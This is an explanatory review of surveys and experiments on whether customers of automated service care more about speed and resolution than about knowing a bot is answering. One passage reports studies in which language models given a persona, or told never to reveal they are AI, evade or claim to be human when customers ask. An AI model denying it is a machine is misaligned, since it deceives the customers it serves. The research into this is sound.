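# Whether customers of automated service value speed and resolution over knowing they are dealing with a machine

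## What customers may want from automated service, and how it is measured

Automated customer service uses software in place of an employee to answer customers' questions and handle their requests. It works by text, in a chat window or messaging app, or by voice over the telephone. Some companies tell customers that a machine is answering, and others do not. Researchers in marketing, operations management and computer science have studied how customers respond in both cases. Their results bear on whether customers care more about getting a fast answer and a solved problem than about knowing they are dealing with a machine, but the results often seem to conflict, partly because researchers use one phrase, such as "customer preference", for several different things.

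### Service bots and their use

A service bot is a program that converses with customers in an employee's place. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) defines chatbots as applications that interact with customers in natural language and answer their questions around the clock. Older chatbots follow scripts, matching a customer's message to a category and returning the reply written for it. Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China, long used a rule-based bot of this kind to classify each customer's problem, and passed problems the bot could not resolve to human workers.

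Newer service bots run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and can carry out tasks as well as talk. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe one that Alibaba developed in 2024, which interprets a customer's request, decides what to do next and does it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes an airline agent that books, changes and cancels reservations and handles refunds and compensation. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the functions available to a similar airline agent, including transfer to a human employee, which is called escalation. Many companies now run bots and employees behind a single chat window, so a customer may deal with either or both in one conversation.

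The difference between the two generations affects how to interpret the evidence. A customer who wants a refund from a bot that cannot issue one has to reach a person, regardless of how they feel about machines. The research firm Gartner (2026) observes that many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, while customers increasingly expect AI to book appointments and update accounts.

Estimates of how many companies use service bots vary widely. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, and that 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. That is about one in twenty of all businesses, and about one in seven of those with 100 or more employees. Surveys of customer service departments give much higher figures. In Roland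 Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), 54% of companies reported using AI in customer service, although fully autonomous service was rare. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, found that the share of service organisations using them rose from 39% in 2025 to 66% in 2026.

Much of the gap comes from the samples, since the Canadian figures include farms and construction firms while Roland Berger surveyed only companies with at least 250 employees. Definitions also affect the figures. About 95% of Roland Berger's respondents had reported using AI a year earlier, and the consultancy attributes the fall mainly to a stricter definition of AI use. The official figure is the safest estimate for the share of all companies, but the share of customers who encounter a bot is probably higher, because large companies use bots more and serve more people.

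### Inbound and outbound contact

Customers usually start inbound contact because they want help, while companies start outbound contact to sell something or to ask for something, such as a late payment. A customer who opens an inbound chat has a reason to put up with a bot, because a quick solution may be worth having from any source. Someone who answers a sales call has no problem to solve and can hang up on learning that the caller is a machine. A loss of sales after disclosure in outbound calls is therefore little guide to how customers who want help with a broken router would react to the same disclosure.

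Most people who report being unsure whether they were dealing with a machine had contacted a business themselves. For *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question AI systems about their identity, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 British adults and collected accounts from Reddit. In the survey, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Of the 356 reports from the survey and Reddit combined, 277 concerned customer service and only 9 concerned cold outreach.

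### Three preferences

Customers who ask for "a real person" may want an employee to handle the matter, to be able to tell whether an employee or a program is answering, or not to be misled about it by the company. Many people want all three, but a customer can want any one of them without the others.

Suppose a phone company has charged a customer, Ruth, twice for the same month. She may want a person only because she expects an employee to see the mistake at once and have the authority to reverse it. In that case, she would not care about being told who is answering, and would not mind learning afterwards that a bot had made the refund.

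She may instead be content with a bot and still want to know that it is one, because the knowledge is useful to her. She would type a few keywords to a program and full sentences to a person, which fits earlier work, cited by Gnewuch and colleagues, in which people used a simpler vocabulary with chatbots. She might also check a bot's answer against her bill more carefully, or find it easier to tell a program that she is short of money this month. If the first reply makes it obvious that she is dealing with a bot, she knows what she wanted to know, and a human name on the screen does not bother her.

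Ruth, a customer disputing a charge, may not care who answers her and may never wonder whether it is a person. An agent called "Emma" apologises, mentions that the same thing once happened on her own bill, and refunds the charge within two minutes. Ruth is satisfied, but a week later she reads that Emma is software. She would not have waited for a person and would have skipped any notice that Emma was a machine, yet she objects to the made-up story about the bill.

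A preference for a person is the hardest of these to interpret because it often rests on a prediction that a person will give better service. Ruth asks for an employee because she thinks an employee will solve the problem. If a bot solved it equally well, her preference might disappear. Any preference that remained would be algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human to a machine that performs as well or better. Researchers can separate this aversion from expectations about quality only by holding the quality of service equal or by making customers believe it is equal.

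### Degrees of concealment

Companies can disclose a bot through labels in the chat window, recorded announcements at the start of a call, statements by the bot itself, and truthful answers when a customer asks whether it is a bot (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, *Disclosure By Design*, 2026). A phone call usually has no screen for a label, so a caller who misses the opening announcement may get no other sign. Laws in the European Union and California now require disclosure in some form. A bot is undisclosed if the company does not tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, even if they guess.

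The mildest form of concealment is silence, where the company doesn't disclose that the agent is a bot and leaves customers to draw their own conclusions. A human persona goes further by giving the bot a first name and a human manner, which encourages customers to assume it is an employee without saying so. Denial is a claim to be human, or not to be a machine, when a customer asks.

Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models describe a weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive. A company may have Claude act as "Aria from TechCorp", but may not have it claim to be human when a user directly and sincerely asks. Anthropic argues that personas are acceptable because the public broadly knows that companies build products on AI models. But customers cannot work out from this general knowledge which chats are automated, and the British survey suggests that many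 people cannot tell. The argument is stronger when the word "AI" appears beside the persona's name.

That last case also shows that human-likeness and concealment are separate, since a bot can chat warmly under a human name while a label above it identifies it as software. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) grades systems by whether they claim human-likeness, agency and selfhood, and puts a chatbot that openly corrects these impressions at a low level. This scale concerns what sort of being a machine appears to be, while silence, persona and denial concern what a customer can learn about who is answering.

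Giving a model a persona can make it less likely to disclose that it is AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), language models revealed that they were AI in more than 99% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when the instructions gave them a professional role. The questions in that study did not directly ask whether the speaker was a machine. *RealityTest* did ask this, using six of the models that had disclosed most readily. The models disclosed in 75–91% of replies with no role, and in 52–78% with a role such as customer service agent. Adding one sentence that told the model never to say it was AI lowered the range to 3–27%.

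For these rates, the researchers counted both evasive answers and outright claims to be human as failures to disclose, so a low disclosure rate does not necessarily mean frequent lying. An evasive answer keeps up the persona without denying being a machine, though a customer who asks and gets a joke in reply may not see much difference.

An automated system can deny being a machine only if a customer asks, and many customers never do. When participants were asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 30.9% of the replies asked directly. Another 37.3% did not try to find out at all, in some cases because the participant had misread the task. A company that promises only to answer truthfully when asked will leave many customers uninformed.

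### Outcome measures

Researchers and companies judge service bots by a handful of outcomes. Each of them can reveal some preferences and is blind to others.

| Measure | What it records | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | The wait for a first reply, or the delay between a message and the response | No preference by itself; the value of speed, if customers can trade waiting against something else |
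| Resolution | Whether the company solved the problem | Whether customers got what they came for; nothing about whom they wanted to get it from |
| Retrial rate | The share of customers who make contact again about the same issue within a set period | The same as resolution, less directly |
| Satisfaction rating | A score that customers give after the conversation | Reactions to outcome, manner and identity, mixed together |
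| Trust | Answers to a questionnaire about the bot or the company | Preferences for knowing and for honesty, if customers know or suspect that the agent is a bot |
| Purchase | Whether the customer buys | The effect of disclosure on a sale, mostly in outbound contact |
| Choice of channel | Whether customers pick the bot or a person when they can have either | Preference for a person, at the prices in waiting time that the choice sets |

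Resolution is hard to observe. *AppSci-Bench* uses simulated customers and problems with known answers, so testers can check that the airline's database ends in exactly the correct state and that the agent has given the customer every required fact. Companies seldom know whether they have solved a real customer's problem, so they count how many customers come back. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of chats at Taobao led to a "retrial", meaning that the customer made contact again about the same issue within seven days. This measure counts customers who give up as successes, and it also records a failure when someone returns to ask when a promised refund will arrive.

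Ratings have other weaknesses. Taobao invites customers to score each chat from one to five, but they rated only 17% of the chats in the study. Those who respond may be unusually pleased or unusually angry. A low score for a bot could mean that it failed, that it was curt, or that the customer dislikes bots, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report ratings and retrials separately, as subjective and objective measures of quality.

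Speed can also be measured in different ways. Wang and colleagues measured the length of a chat, which averaged a little under eight minutes, and the delay before each reply, which averaged about 15 seconds. Neither measure includes the time a customer waits to reach a worker, which may be long even if the worker is fast. A chat may also be short because the customer left.

Earlier experiments on disclosure, tabulated by Gnewuch and colleagues, measured still other outcomes, including trust in the chatbot, overall evaluation of the service and attitude towards the company's website. Two experiments that both find that disclosure "hurts" may therefore have found different harms, and perhaps neither measured whether the customer's problem was solved.

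### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what people say they want in a survey or an interview, while a revealed preference is what their choices show. The two often differ in customer service. A customer can tick "I prefer a human" in a survey without giving anything up, but if the phone company offers her a bot now or an employee in twenty minutes, she has to decide whether talking to a person is worth the wait.

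Economists tend to trust choices more for this reason, but choices reveal a preference only among options that people know they have. A customer who mistakes an undisclosed bot for an employee hasn't chosen to forgo disclosure. Ruth's two pleasant minutes with Emma would look like complete satisfaction in the company's records, which would not include her objection a week later. Behaviour is good evidence of how customers trade speed against dealing with a person, but it is poor evidence of how much they value honesty unless they learn the truth while someone is still measuring their behaviour. To find out how much customers value honesty, researchers have to ask them, or tell them afterwards that they dealt with a machine.

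Even when customers choose freely, comparing those who used a bot with those who used a person can mislead, because people with simple problems may pick the bot. Companies also send simple problems to the bot. At Taobao, the AI agent received only standardised issues, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. Comparing its results with those of all other chats would have meant comparing easy cases with hard ones.

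Random assignment makes the groups differ, on average, only in whether they get the bot, so any gap in outcomes beyond what chance would produce is the bot's effect. Alibaba divided 647 service workers by employee number. Of these, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled the suitable chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The platform marked suitable chats in both groups, so Wang and colleagues could compare the same kind of chat across them. They found no systematic differences between the groups in the two weeks before the trial.

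However, a randomized experiment measures only the effect of what it randomizes. Alibaba's experiment randomized whether an AI agent or an employee took the suitable chats, so it can measure how the agent affected speed, retrials and ratings, but not how telling customers about the agent would affect them. Testing that requires giving all customers the same bot and randomizing who is told that it is a bot.

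## What customers say in surveys

Most published evidence about what customers want from automated service comes from surveys, and companies that sell to customer service departments paid for many of them. The results look contradictory. In surveys published in 2026, between 58% and 85% of consumers preferred a person to a machine, yet 85% of respondents to another survey said they would probably embrace a machine that nearly always solved their problem. Much of the contradiction comes from the wording of the questions.

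### Access to a person

In February and March 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, some of them buying for a business. Of these, 87% said it was essential that companies using generative AI in customer service offer a way to reach a human, while 50% said such AI makes their interactions easier. A customer can hold both views, since someone happy to start with a bot may still insist on being able to reach a human. Customers unwilling to deal with AI at all most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds.

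The 87% is therefore weak evidence of how many customers want to start with a person. It mostly reflects a wish to be able to reach a person if the bot fails, and respondents could ask for that option without giving anything up. Experiments on gatekeeper aversion, the reluctance to start with a stage that may fail, test what people would give up for it.

In the same survey, Gartner (2026) found that 49% of respondents would have been willing to use a chatbot in their most recent service interaction if the company had provided one, but only 7% used one. Gartner attributes the gap to memories of bad experiences, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Part of the gap may exist because some companies did not offer a chatbot.

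These customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT for their service problem as the company's own chatbot. Gartner found that use of such tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. People who consult ChatGPT about a broken router have knowingly chosen a machine, so a general dislike of machines can't fully explain why they avoid the company's bot.

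Gladly, which sells AI software for customer service, commissioned Wakefield Research to survey 1,000 US consumers. EMARKETER's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty* reports that 59% preferred to start with AI, but 45% liked doing so only if they could easily get to a human. The survey also found that 57% expected a clear route to a person within five exchanges.

Gladly's best-known figures are that 88% of customers had their issue resolved and only 22% preferred the company afterward. According to Business Journal Daily, the 88% covers issues resolved "through AI or a hybrid AI-to-human interaction". The web page for Gladly's *2026 Customer Expectations Report* (2026) shortens this to "resolved by AI", although employees solved some of those issues. The 22% is hard to interpret without the same figure for customers whom an employee served from the start,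 because few people come to prefer a company for fixing a problem such as a billing error.

*AI Consumer Research* (2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found a similar wish for access to people among the 5,026 bank customers it surveyed in April 2026. Of these, 59% were highly concerned that increased use of AI in finance would leave them unable to discuss their needs with a real person. When asked for their main barriers to using AI for their own money, 42% put a preference for speaking to a human in their top three. But 31% of those who already used AI saw an advantage in not having to discuss financial difficulties with another person.

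In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. The headline of The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) presents this as a view about customer support, but the result may not apply there, because a hearing over someone's benefits is very different from a late parcel.

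### How the wording changes the answer

Customers express the strongest preference for people when they are simply asked to choose between a person and AI. In spring 2026 the polling company OnePoll surveyed 6,000 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada for AnswerConnect (2026), which sells telephone answering by human receptionists. When contacting a business, 85% would rather speak to a real person than to AI. The question didn't specify how long they would wait for the person or whether the AI would solve the problem, so respondents had to judge both from experience, and someone whose last bot kept repeating itself will imagine another like it.

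Invoca's *The B2C Buyer Experience Report 2026* (2026) asked whether people would prefer a human or a machine "when both options are equally available", which removes at least some of the difference in waiting. Invoca, which sells AI for sales and service calls, surveyed 693 Americans in May 2026, all of whom had made an expensive or complex purchase in the past year. Nearly 60% preferred a human, as did 58% of its British sample of 663. The share is well below AnswerConnect's, even though people making large purchases might be expected to want human help more than most. The samples differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the wording.

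Verint, another seller of automation, surveyed 5,000 US consumers in early 2026. Ballard's *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* reports that 61% preferred a human agent and 39% preferred AI. Of those who preferred a human, 69% said they would switch to automated self-service "if it could fully resolve their issue". They make up about 42% of the whole sample, which, with the 39% who already preferred AI, leaves about 19% who would still want a person. SalesTechStar's *New Verint Survey Reveals Rising Customer Service Expectations* gives the 69% figure without saying that it covers only people who preferred humans.

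Metrigy (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 503 adults in the United States and Canada in November 2025 and found almost the opposite. At first, 84.9% preferred a human agent to an AI agent. When they were assured that either would resolve the issue, 80.1% still preferred the human.

The share of customers who want a person even when the machine works is 19% on Verint's figures and 80% on Metrigy's. Both figures can be right, because Verint asked what people would accept and Metrigy asked what they would prefer. Ruth, the customer the phone company charged twice, might accept a bot that was certain to refund her but still choose an employee who was just as certain to.

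Metrigy's question comes close to measuring algorithm aversion because it holds success equal, but it probably overstates that aversion. Respondents may not have believed that humans and machines would be equally successful. Their reasons for wanting humans included the ability to understand the issue and confidence in a proper resolution, both of which are predictions about performance. Even when two agents both solve a problem, one may require much more effort from the customer.

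The most favourable result for bots comes from Parloa (2026), which sells AI agents and commissioned a survey of 1,001 US adults. It reports that 85% were very or somewhat likely to "embrace" an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. A later Parloa release describes the same 85% as willing to "continue using" such a system. That is a smaller commitment, because customers who continue using a system have already seen it work.

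That difference might help explain why the two surveys disagree about age. Parloa found the most support, 89.5%, among people aged 60 and over. In Verint's survey, among customers who preferred humans, 93% of those aged 18–34 and 88% of those aged 35–54 would switch, so the share among older customers must have been well below the overall 69%. Older customers may be reluctant to try a bot but content to keep using one that has worked for them.

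Parloa also measured indifference more directly, and 44% of respondents said they care only about the result, not whether AI or a human delivered it. That is a large group, but about half as large as one would infer from the 85% figure.

| Survey | What respondents had to consider | What the question left open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerConnect | A real person or AI when contacting a business | Waiting time and success | 85% prefer a person |
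| Invoca (US) | A human or AI, both equally available | Success | Nearly 60% prefer a person |
| Metrigy | A human or AI, with resolution assured | Waiting time and effort | 80.1% prefer a person |
| Ballard (Verint) | Automation that could fully resolve the issue | Whether a person would still be preferable | 69% of those who prefer people would switch |
| Parloa | Automation that resolves nine issues in ten | Whether a person would still be preferable | 85% likely to embrace it |

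Extreme answer options can make customers seem less willing to use bots than they are. YouGov surveyed 2,222 people in Britain in November 2025 for Pega, a software company that promotes AI agents. Compare the Cloud's *UK Consumers Demand More from AI-Powered Customer Service* reports that just 2% wanted to interact exclusively with generative AI chatbots. Many people who are glad to use a bot to check a delivery date would not want to use bots for everything.

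### Resolution and speed

When surveys list resolution and speed separately, resolution usually ranks higher. In AnswerConnect's survey, 71% said that resolving the reason for the call matters most, 56% chose knowledge, 43% friendliness and 36% speed. Respondents could evidently pick more than one answer. Glance's *75% of consumers left frustrated by AI customer service* reports a similar figure, 68%, for complete resolution. Metrigy (2026) likewise concluded in its consumer index for the first quarter of 2026 that trust and a definitive resolution matter more to consumers than a fast response.

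Verint seems to be the exception. Ballard writes that customers' top priority is getting their issue resolved quickly, which combines speed with resolution. The chart beside it instead labels the top item as prompt information from agents. Neither version shows that customers would accept a worse answer to get it sooner.

The best independent evidence on priorities comes from Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). The research institute NORC surveyed 4,073 US adults for the American consumer organisation in September and October 2025, using a randomly recruited panel. Respondents chose up to three priorities for improving their financial services; 42% included better customer service and 18% included faster decisions. Asked about the benefits of AI, they nearly reversed the order, with 41% choosing faster decisions and 18% better customer service.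 Respondents may have taken "faster decisions" to mean loan approvals, though, so the figure is only a rough guide to how they feel about waiting for an answer.

Rankings may understate how much speed matters. In the FCA's survey, only 9% put saving a significant amount of time among the top three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their money. The analysts also tested how strongly eight expected benefits were associated with willingness to use particular AI services. Saving time ranked first for services that gave advice or asked permission before each action, but seventh for services that acted alone. People may not think to name time as a reason even when it influences them. However, this is a correlation, and people who like AI may just expect more benefits from it.

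Waiting ranks high when surveys ask customers what frustrates them. AnswerConnect found that 31% were most frustrated by waiting on hold and 30% by talking to an AI agent or chatbot. Parloa's respondents chose a bot that doesn't understand them slightly more often than long hold times (25.9% to 22.8%). According to Invoca's *2026 Report* (2026), 35% of consumers prefer AI when it lets them skip the hold queue.

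### What the sponsors gain

Verint, Gladly, Parloa and Invoca all benefit if customers appear to dislike only bad bots, because companies can then solve the problem by buying better ones. Ballard calls the rising preference for humans "a verdict on how AI is all too often deployed". Parloa's chief marketing officer, Latané Conant, says that "nobody is against automation if it works", although about 15% of Parloa's respondents did not say they would keep using a bot that worked nine times in ten.

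Companies that sell replacements for old phone menus and chatbots also benefit from publicising how much people hate them. Parloa, which builds AI agents, publicised the finding that 53.6% of respondents had tried to get around an automated system, some of them by yelling "human" into the phone. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*, found the results striking from a company that builds such agents. Parloa's own headline for the same survey was about Americans who would switch brands to avoid being on hold.

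AnswerConnect has a commercial interest in showing that the preference for people will last, because it sells human receptionists under the slogan "Pledge People, Not Bots". Many of the 45 statistics it published are about AI that failed or frustrated people, but none are about whether people would use AI that worked. Gartner and Metrigy sell research and advice, so they have less of a stake in either answer, though both benefit when service managers feel they need guidance.

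A sponsor's interest is easiest to see in its choice of survey questions, and does not make its figures false. Results deserve more confidence when sellers of AI and sellers of human service agree on them, because the two groups have opposite reasons to slant the results. Both report that many customers prefer a person under present conditions, and that a large majority want companies to identify their bots.

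Consumer Reports asked how comfortable people would be with a "chatbot that can access your account and fix a billing issue", which is close to what Ruth needs. Only 35% were very or somewhat comfortable, far below Parloa's 85%, even though this chatbot could fix the problem. Some of the discomfort may be about account access, since data security was respondents' top priority for financial services. Among those who had knowingly dealt with a financial company's service chatbot, 36% felt positive about the encounter and 42% felt negative.

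### Wanting disclosure

Consumer Reports also asked people whether they agreed that companies should tell them when AI plays a part in their financial services. Of those asked, 74% agreed strongly and 18% agreed somewhat. This statement is easy to agree with, because information sounds useful and respondents gain nothing by refusing it. The wording covers both bots that talk to customers and AI that works behind the scenes, such as fraud detection.

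Commercial surveys about service bots give similar figures. Invoca found that 83% of its American respondents thought it important for a company's AI to identify itself clearly, including 57% who said it mattered a great deal. In Britain the figures were 82% and 54%. In AnswerConnect's survey, 85% wanted a clear indication when they were interacting with AI. Adobe reports that 91% of consumers think the law or some other rule should require companies to disclose bots.

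Pew Research Center (2026), a non-commercial polling organisation, gave people more room to say no. It surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about AI in healthcare, naming particular tasks and offering "yes", "no" and "not sure". As Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans say they should be told if AI is being used* (2026) shows, support for disclosure depended on the task:

| Use of AI by a healthcare provider | Should tell patients | Need not |
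|---|---|---|
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

Of the tasks Pew asked about, booking a medical appointment is the closest to ordinary customer service, and a third of Americans saw no need for disclosure in that case. Pew did not ask specifically about patients talking to the AI, and that omission could have raised the figure. Even so, the results suggest that the near-unanimous demand for disclosure in other surveys would shrink if they asked about simple errands.

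AnswerConnect's 85% for disclosure and 36% for speed are not directly comparable. Respondents could support disclosure without giving up anything, while speed had to compete with resolution, knowledge and friendliness for a place among the things that matter most. The published results of the speed question do not include honesty about who is answering. None of these surveys asked customers how much longer they would wait, or how much more often they would accept an unsolved problem, in return for disclosure.

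### Mistaking a bot for a person

In Invoca's American survey, 37% said they had at some time talked to AI thinking it was a human, and realised afterwards. The British figure was 30%. An earlier OnePoll survey of 6,000 consumers, published by AnywhereWorks, found that 38% had called a company believing they were speaking to a person and then realised it was an automated system.

Invoca emphasizes the other 63% of Americans and concludes that nearly two-thirds of consumers "can't reliably tell" AI from a person. ZDNet Korea (2026) went further in its headline, saying that two in three consumers are fooled. The survey question can't support either claim, because the 63% in Invoca's *AI in Customer Experience* (2026) combines 49% who said they had never been fooled with 14% who weren't sure. The 49% could include people who always spot a bot, people who have never dealt with one, and people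 who mistook one for a human and never found out. CX Foundation (2026), a trade publication, is suspicious of the 49%, with some reason, since people can't report a mistake they haven't discovered.

For the same reason, the true share of people who have mistaken a bot for a person is probably above 37%, unless many respondents misremember. This share measures how many people have ever made the mistake, not how often it happens per conversation. Someone who contacts companies every week has more chances to make it than someone who calls twice a year, and a person who made one mistake in ten years counts the same as a person who made ten in one year. The British survey in *RealityTest* has the same limit because it asked whether people had ever been unsure.

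### Knowing who answers and not being misled

Surveys seldom separate a wish to know who is answering from an objection to deception. AnswerConnect's survey comes closest, with 81% of respondents considering it an ethical concern if AI pretends to be a real person. Its summary reports that 81% believe this is "unethical", which is a stronger judgement. The word "pretends" is also vague. Some respondents may have pictured a bot that denies being a machine, and others a bot with a human name that nobody questioned. The 81% figure therefore does not show how many customers would object if a company gave its bot a human name or did not disclose that it was a machine.

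The remarks Invoca quotes from respondents show the distinction better than its percentages. One American said of undisclosed AI, "It feels like a lie." A British buyer of financial services felt very negative about discovering late that an apparent human was AI, but positive about AI known from the start. That customer objected to the surprise rather than the machine. Another customer found it "irrelevant who sorts my issues as long as they are sorted", and a young customer who noticed the AI only at the end said the conversation had gone really well. Invoca chose these remarks, so they show that all four attitudes exist but not how common each is.

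Of the three preferences, the wish to know whether one is dealing with a machine has the most consistent survey support, at least when respondents don't have to give anything up for it. Surveys also show that most customers want to be able to reach a person, and that many would rather start with one. It is unclear how much of that preference would remain if the bot worked, because results vary so much with the question asked. There is least evidence on the wish not to be misled. Most people object in principle to a bot posing as a person, but a general question cannot show whether they would still object after getting a quick refund from one.

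## Experiments in which customers choose between a bot and a wait for a person

Customers in surveys such as Gartner's can ask for access to a human without giving anything up. In a choice experiment, they have to give something up to reach a human, usually time spent waiting, and researchers record which option they take. These experiments can also help show whether people avoid bots because they are machines or because they often fail and pass the customer on.

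### When starting with the bot saves time

Suppose the phone company charged Ruth twice. She can wait six minutes for an employee, who will then take four minutes to refund her, or she can start with a bot that takes one minute and solves 60% of problems like hers. If the bot fails, she joins the same queue and spends the full ten minutes waiting and being served. Starting with the bot takes 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 minutes on average, though she will actually finish after either one minute or 11.

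More generally, if the bot takes *b* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, and the employee takes *h* minutes including the queue, starting with the bot takes *b* + (1 − *p*)*h* minutes on average. That is less than *h* when *p* is greater than *b*/*h*, which is 10% in Ruth's case. A bot that usually fails is therefore still worth trying if it fails quickly. If it took seven minutes, it would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save her time on average.

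If Ruth knows all this and still joins the queue, she is giving up five minutes on average to avoid something, which could be the risk of an 11-minute call, the nuisance of being passed on, or the machine itself. Outside a laboratory, she may also not believe that the bot has a 60% chance of solving her problem. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% is right to refuse the bot, because starting with it would take 10.5 minutes on average. A company that sees customers skipping its bot can't tell which of these reasons applies.

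Many customers have good reason to expect little from bots. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, surveyed 400 Americans about a recent encounter with either a bot or an employee. Bots had resolved 34–42% of the requests and employees 79–87%. More than three-quarters of bot users had waited less than a minute, but at most a third of those who dealt with an employee had. The figures date from 2022 and 2023, and newer bots may do better. Even a bot that succeeded 40% of the time, though, would cut Ruth's average from ten minutes to seven.

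In the second half of that survey, Kagan and colleagues asked 202 people which of four statements described them best:

| Preference and reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Live agents, because they can handle more complicated requests | 54% |
| Chatbots, because they are faster to reach | 17% |
| Live agents, because I like interacting with a human | 16% |
| Chatbots, because I do not like interacting with a human | 12% |

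About 70% of respondents preferred dealing with a person, much as in the commercial surveys, but most of them gave competence as the reason. Respondents who enjoy dealing with a person only slightly outnumbered those who would rather avoid it. Each respondent had to choose a single statement, so some of those who chose competence may also enjoy dealing with a person.

### A task that costs real seconds

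Kagan and colleagues then ran three online experiments, since published in a journal as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants waited while a bar filled on the screen, pressed keys when prompted, and could move on once their request was "resolved", but they had no real problem to solve.

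On one route, participants waited in line for a live agent, whose service always succeeded. On the other, they went straight to a chatbot. If the chatbot failed, they had to wait in line and then be served by a live agent.

Each participant made 33 choices between the two routes, in three lists of 11. In the short version, the live agent always took 40 seconds, half in line and half in service. The chatbot normally took 20 seconds and succeeded half the time, with another 40 seconds to come after a failure, so the two routes took equally long on average. Each list varied one of these numbers:

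- the chatbot's success rate, from 25% to 75%
- the chatbot's service time, from 30 seconds down to 10
- the wait in line after the chatbot failed, from 40 seconds down to zero

The long version doubled all times. In each list of 11 choices, the live agent was faster on average in the first five, the two routes tied in the sixth, and the chatbot was faster in the last five. Someone who cared only about average time would therefore choose the chatbot five or six times per list.

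After the choices, the computer drew one from each list, and the participant had to sit through all three. Pay did not depend on how long this took, so a poor choice only wasted time. The stakes were small. At its most attractive, the chatbot saved 10 seconds on average in the short version and 20 in the long one. Participants in the short version earned about $6.65 for 18 minutes, which makes 10 seconds worth roughly six cents.

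The last choice in the third list is a useful test because choosing the chatbot could save time but never add any. There was no line after a failure, so the chatbot route took 20 seconds if the chatbot succeeded and 40 if it failed, while the live agent always took 40. Anyone who refused the chatbot disliked the transfer, disliked the machine, or hadn't worked out the times.

### Separating the process from the machine

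Kagan and colleagues tested seven versions of the task. They excluded participants who failed questions about the instructions or checks for consistent choices, leaving 1,201 of the 1,532 they had recruited.

| Version of the task | Participants | Uptake of the chatbot route, short waits | Uptake, long waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels; second stage certain | 207 | 41% of choices | 39% of choices |
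| No labels; second stage only after a failure | 183 | Lower than when the second stage was certain | Lower than when the second stage was certain |
| Labelled "Live Agent" and "Chatbot" | 207 | No clear change from the unlabelled task | Lower than in the unlabelled task |
| Labelled; average times shown | 214 | No clear change from labels alone | Up to 20 points higher than with labels alone |
| Labelled; chatbot always offers a solution, even a wrong one | 213 | 5–10 points lower than with labels alone, where the chatbot was faster | No clear change |
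| Labelled; a real person as the live agent | 91 | 7 points lower than with labels alone | Not tested |
| Labelled; a held button for the live agent | 86 | 10 points lower than with labels alone | Not tested |

The first three versions separate gatekeeper aversion from algorithm aversion. In research on service operations, a gatekeeper is a first stage that handles what it can and passes on the rest, like a nurse who decides which patients need a doctor. People can dislike such a process whether a person or a machine handles the first stage. The researchers measured this dislike without mentioning machines by calling the two routes "Channel A" and "Channel B" and making them look alike.

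In the simplest version, Channel B always had two service stages with a line between them, so participants knew exactly how long it would take. They still chose it less often than its speed justified. When waits were short, they chose it in 4.47 of every 11 choices instead of the expected 5.5. Each step down a list changed the time difference by two seconds, so the average participant gave up about two seconds in 40 to avoid a second stage. Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance transfer aversion.

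Even fewer participants chose the bot when they could not know whether they would need the second stage. The average times had not changed, so the drop reflects risk aversion, in this case a dislike of not knowing how long the whole process will take. Transfer aversion and risk aversion together make up gatekeeper aversion.

Finally, the researchers labelled the routes as chatbot or human and gave each its own prompts, so any further fall in uptake of the chatbot route would be algorithm aversion. Uptake barely fell when waits were short and fell more when they were long, but the labels lowered it by no more than ten percentage points in either case. By contrast, when the chatbot route was faster, between 10% and 70% of participants refused it, depending on the version and the time saved. Many refused it even when they did not know it represented a chatbot, so most of the reluctance was about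 the process.

The evidence that the label mattered at all is thin. Its effect was barely statistically significant with long waits (p = 0.046, in a test for an effect in one direction) and not significant in the whole sample. The estimates for short and long waits are also close enough that chance could explain the difference. Kagan and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion when the stakes are high, which is plausible, but this comparison alone does not establish it.

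Two preliminary tests made the bot and the person perform identically. In one, 113 people tried 20 seconds with each and then chose one for another 40 seconds, and 56 of them chose the live agent. In the other, 100 people chose between two first stages that each succeeded half the time, one labelled as a person and one as a chatbot, and 49 chose the person. Samples of this size might not reveal a preference of 55 to 45, but they would reveal one as large as that in Metrigy's survey, in which 80% still preferred a human after hearing that either would resolve the issue.

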